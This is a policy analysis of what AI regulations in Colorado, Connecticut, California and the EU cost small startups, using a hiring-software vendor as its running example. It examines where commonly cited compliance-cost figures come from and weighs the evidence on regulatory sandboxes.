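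The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation. If a court treated missing documents as a separate violation for each of 100 customers, the company could owe $2 million, half its yearly revenue. Until 2030, however, the attorney general must first warn the company and allow 60 days to fix any problem that can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) budgets 0.4 of a lawyer's post to write the rules and projects only a minimal increase in workload afterwards, which doesn't suggest an enforcement campaign against small vendors.

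Enforcement may not start on time. xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and a federal court order now also covers the act that replaced it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to seek an injunction, and that the attorney general can't enforce the new act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. Employers and vendors still have to prepare for January 1 because they can't know whether the court will side with xAI.

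Connecticut's hiring rules are lighter. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5, 2026), among other things, requires vendors to give employers the information they need for two kinds of notice to applicants and staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that the rules don't require bias audits or risk assessments. But courts and the state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, so employers will probably prefer vendors that have done some.

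A vendor can also agree by contract to provide the employer's notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026). A small vendor might win customers by handling this paperwork, and it could reuse the same notice for each customer with small changes. But a large employer could also make taking on the notices a condition of buying.

Other parts of SB 5 apply to startups that have nothing to do with hiring. Since October 1, 2026, anyone who sells consumers a subscription to an AI product has had to disclose limits on its use and get the customer's written acceptance of the key terms. From January 2027, companies that offer AI companions will need a protocol for detecting users at risk of suicide. Both duties apply to companies of any size. A third rule, on marking AI-generated content, covers only services with more than a million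 monthly users, though a company with very few employees could have that many.

### California's privacy threshold

California regulates automated decisions mainly through its privacy law. In September 2025, the state's privacy agency completed regulations that require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. In many cases, businesses must also let people opt out or see how the technology reached its result. Businesses already using the technology this way have until January 1, 2027, to comply.

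These rules bind only businesses that the privacy law covers. A company qualifies if its yearly revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. The 20-person vendor with $4 million in sales would probably have no direct duties, but its larger customers would ask it for information about the software to meet their own.

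Separate employment rules apply to much smaller companies. Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have required employers with five or more staff to keep records from automated hiring systems for four years. Employers can also use anti-bias testing as evidence to defend themselves. The regulations do not require testing, although an op-ed in Fortune describes it as a requirement in California.

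### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act requires far more. It classes software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk", so the provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of its training data, keep detailed technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and run a quality management system that covers all of this. Providers of hiring software check their own compliance, so they need no outside approval before selling it. The act applies to anyone who sells AI systems in the EU, including companies based elsewhere.

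These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products such as machinery.

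The omnibus also extended easier treatment to more companies. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* describes lighter registration and documentation for companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A vendor with €4 million in turnover therefore risks a fine of at most €120,000, compared with up to €20 million under GDPR.

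The European Commission had proposed that providers who judged their own systems exempt from the high-risk category shouldn't have to register them. Loyens & Loeff's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored that duty in the final deal. The deal also lets the EU limit the act's requirements where equivalent product safety rules already apply, which should help makers of medical devices and machinery more than software startups.

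ACT, a trade group whose members had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, says in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) that the omnibus addresses several of their concerns. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. Raposo's view seems closer to the truth for the hiring-software company, which gets 16 more months and somewhat shorter documents but still has to do most of what the 2024 act required.

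Repeated changes to the rules also cost startups money. A startup that paid a consultant in early 2026 to prepare impact assessments for Colorado, or a full set of EU documents for August, spent money before it had to, and in Colorado's case on duties that no longer exist. A large company can afford to prepare for a law that never takes effect, but a startup has to guess whether the deadline will move. Over the last two years, startups that ignored the deadlines because they expected a delay saved money.

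### Where the cost figures come from

Four numbers recur in arguments about what AI rules cost small companies. Three appear in the Fortune op-ed, which doesn't name the studies they come from.

The op-ed says that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. This figure comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission by Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS and colleagues. They estimated that meeting the requirements in the draft AI Act would add €29,277 to the cost of an example AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. Three members of the team, Moritz Laurer, Renda and Timothy Yeung, later published a clarification because people were applying the figure to all AI. The 17% figure applies only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and assumes the developer wasn't already doing any of the required work. A company that already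 tested and documented its product would pay less.

The 17% is thus an upper estimate for one kind of European product under a draft that has since changed twice. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) keeps part of that qualification with the phrase "up to 17%". The op-ed omits it and uses the number in an argument about American state laws, most of which require much less. The estimate also doesn't show whether small companies pay proportionally more, because it covers a system of only one size and so can't distinguish a fixed cost of €29,277 from one that would grow with the system.

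Marino and Lane also say that the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system, citing a 2024 article by Koh and co-authors. The figure dates back to at least 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, wrote that a company with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 to deploy a high-risk system, which would cut its profits by 40%. Most of that sum is for the quality management system, which Renda and colleagues had estimated would cost between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus a year's maintenance comes to €401,400.

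That cost applies only to a company with no quality system, and many makers of regulated products already have one. A 20-person software startup probably doesn't. For a vendor with €4 million in revenue, setting one up would cost between 5% and 8% of a year's sales, and maintaining it would cost almost 2% each year after that. A rival with €400 million in revenue would pay at most about 0.1% in the first year. The €400,000 figure is therefore misleading as an average but reasonable as a worst case for a young company, and it is better evidence than the 17% figure that the EU's duties weigh most on small firms. The act lets providers scale the system to their size, which should lower the cost, but nobody will know by how much until companies have done it.

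According to the op-ed, California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements cost a small business almost $16,000 a year. That figure probably comes from estimates for the package of regulations that included the automated-decision rules, but the package also covers security audits and privacy risk assessments for companies that use no AI. For a business with $4 million in revenue, $16,000 is 0.4% of revenue. Most companies that small don't have to comply, so the figure applies to an unusual small business that handles a lot of personal data.

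The op-ed attributes PerceptIn's compliance costs to American regulation, but all three examples in its source, Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, are from outside the United States. According to the op-ed, this self-driving startup budgeted $10,000 for "America's artificial intelligence regulations", ended up paying over $344,000 per deployment, and recently went out of business. In the source, the $10,000 was the budget for a pilot in a European city, where officials asked for a plan covering 40 risky situations. The work took 400 person-days instead of 20 and cost $200,000. The other two examples are a year of testing in China, which cost $300,000, and two years of preparation in Japan, which cost $500,000, much of it for a marketing campaign to win officials' confidence.

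The article puts the average compliance cost of a deployment at $344,000, compared with about $150,000 for research and development, but doesn't show the calculation. It also isn't independent, since it refers to "our first-hand experience" with PerceptIn, and the company's founder, Shaoshan Liu, co-wrote the first work it cites. The op-ed credits the analysis to Harvard Kennedy School researchers, but the Kennedy School Review is a student publication. The lack of independence is no reason to dismiss the account, because an insider can know costs that nobody else sees. But the account covers one company's experience of getting permission to run vehicles on public roads, so it is weak evidence about selling software to employers.

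The op-ed also cites the article's finding that a 200% rise in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. This result comes from a simulation and follows from its assumptions. For a tripling of the fixed cost to take 20 points off the margin, that cost must have started at 10% of revenue, and the simulation assumes another 5% in variable compliance costs. A startup whose compliance costs rose from 15% to 35% of revenue would be in trouble, but the article offers no evidence that startups in general are in that position.

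The op-ed says that in many places a three-person team building a hiring tool has the same basic obligations as a company with a thousand employees. Despite problems with the op-ed's numbers, this general point is true in Colorado and Connecticut.

### Different rules in different states

Critics of state regulation often begin with the number of bills. The op-ed counts more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, of which at least 145 became law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 bills and 131 laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. On either count, almost nine in ten bills did not become law.

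Most of the laws that passed don't concern a typical startup. They include limits on what state agencies may do with AI, bans on sexual deepfakes and orders to study the subject. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 210 bills in 2025 that could affect how private companies build or use AI, and about 20 of them passed. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) divides the better-known state laws into frontier laws and laws on particular uses of generative AI, such as companions and digital replicas of performers. Colorado's act fits neither group because it covers important decisions across many industries. A startup that makes coding tools would have few duties under any of these laws.

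The hiring-software company faces manageable differences between states. One document covering the product's purpose, data, limits and instructions for review would meet most of Colorado's requirements for vendors and supply much of what a Connecticut employer needs. New York City has a different kind of requirement, an annual independent bias audit for certain hiring tools. The op-ed's example of conflicting rules relied partly on Colorado's impact assessment requirement, which the state has since repealed.

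AI companions are a better example of the problem. FPF lists eight other states with rules for chatbots that can sustain relationships, and Colorado has since passed its own. Connecticut requires a reminder that the companion isn't human every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. FPF suggests that companies may use the one-hour interval for everyone. A small company can often deal with differing rules this way, by following the strictest one, but that is harder when a law is vague. Connecticut requires "evidence-based methods" for detecting users at risk but doesn't define them, so a startup may not be able to tell which version of the rule is strictest.

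The cost of the patchwork depends on this overlap. Suppose ten states regulate a product, and meeting one state's rules from scratch costs $20,000. If the rules have nothing in common, the company pays $200,000. If four fifths of the work carries over, it pays $20,000 for the first state and $4,000 for each of the other nine, for a total of $56,000. Counting laws can't distinguish between these cases, and there is no good survey of what startups spend on complying with the laws.

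The largest estimate of what the patchwork of state AI laws costs comes from CCIA. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated that replacing these laws with a single federal standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, on the assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster without state laws and become more productive. Broadband Breakfast notes that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. If adoption sped up by half as much, and tax revenue rose in proportion, the estimate would fall to about $320 billion. Even if the $600 billion figure is right, it doesn't help show whether state laws entrench large companies, because it doesn't measure what startups pay or whether they would gain more than large companies.

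CCIA, whose members include Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, opposed SB 5 at a hearing and asked Connecticut's governor to veto it. If differing state laws gave these companies a valuable advantage over startups, they might put less effort into opposing such laws. This is only weak evidence against an advantage, since incumbents can gain from a rule that costs them money, but a lab's support for regulation is about equally weak evidence of capture.

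Congress is not close to settling the matter. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act concerns only frontier developers, so passing it would apparently leave the rules on hiring software and chatbots unchanged.

### Measured effects on startups

Nobody has yet measured conclusively how use-based AI rules affect startups' funding, entry or choice of location, because the laws are too new. Colorado's act isn't in force, Connecticut's requirement for hiring notices begins next October, and the EU's duties for high-risk systems are a year away. Investors may already be reacting, as some did to GDPR, but many other things have affected AI funding since 2024, which makes any effect of the rules hard to isolate.

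In 2022 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, surveyed 113 European AI startups about the EU's draft AI Act. A third thought their systems would be high-risk, well above the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%, and 16% were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI development. The survey recorded only what startups expected to do, and they had a strong incentive to tell lawmakers that the act would hurt them. The gap between the startups' and the Commission's estimates of high-risk systems may be more informative. It suggests either that regulated uses are unusually common among startups or that many founders couldn't tell whether the act would cover them.

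New York City's hiring law has been in force since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found bias audits on the websites of 18 of 391 employers and the required notices on 13. Employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. But with so few employers visibly complying, the law is unlikely to have reshaped the market for hiring software, and its first years can't show what strict enforcement would do.

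### Sandboxes and lighter duties

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product with real customers under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The best evidence that sandboxes help startups comes from British finance. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli and colleagues (2020) studied the sandbox that the UK's financial regulator opened in 2016. It admitted companies in successive groups, so the economists could compare companies that had entered with similar ones that hadn't. Companies that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

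At that rate, a startup that would have raised £2 million would raise £2.3 million, and the extra £300,000 would more than pay for the compliance work in the Colorado example. Part of the gain may come from selection, though, because the regulator chose companies it considered promising. Cornelli and colleagues think admission to the sandbox reassured investors who couldn't easily judge the company themselves. A sandbox that admitted every applicant would probably raise funding by less, because admission would no longer set a company apart from other applicants.

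AI startups may also have less to gain from a sandbox. A British financial startup usually needs a licence before it can trade, and the sandbox let it start earlier. A hiring-software company in Colorado can sell without a licence, so a sandbox could spare it some paperwork and perhaps a fine, but not a long wait for approval. The benefit should be larger for AI in medicine or lending, where a startup may first need permission from another regulator.

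Governments have been slow to set up AI sandboxes. Utah, Texas and Delaware have adopted sandbox frameworks, according to FPF. Connecticut has only ordered officials to plan one, with recommendations due by January 2028, three months after its hiring notices begin. EU countries originally had to open theirs by August 2026, the same month the high-risk duties were to start. The omnibus moved the deadline to August 2, 2027, which leaves startups that wait for their country's sandbox as little as four months to learn from it before the duties apply to hiring software.

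Lighter duties reach more companies than a sandbox can, because nobody has to apply, but customers may still demand more than the law does. A bank that buys hiring software has its own duties under the AI Act and may ask for full documentation from a supplier that is legally allowed to write a shorter version. Standard forms would help, since a bank is more likely to accept a simplified document if the regulator has published the template. The EU's new cutoff of 750 employees is also so generous that a company of 20 competes against companies of 700 that get the same relief and can spread the remaining cost over far more sales.

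Kennedy School Review proposes specialist firms that would handle compliance for many startups at once, turning part of a fixed cost into a fee, as payroll companies did for tax. Marino and Lane want software to check compliance, arguing that AI products change too often for people to do it by hand. A program could recheck a hiring tool after every update, but they warn that its most damaging error would be passing a product that breaks the rules. The startup would still be liable for that error, and a 20-person company might never find it without paying for the expert the program was meant to replace.
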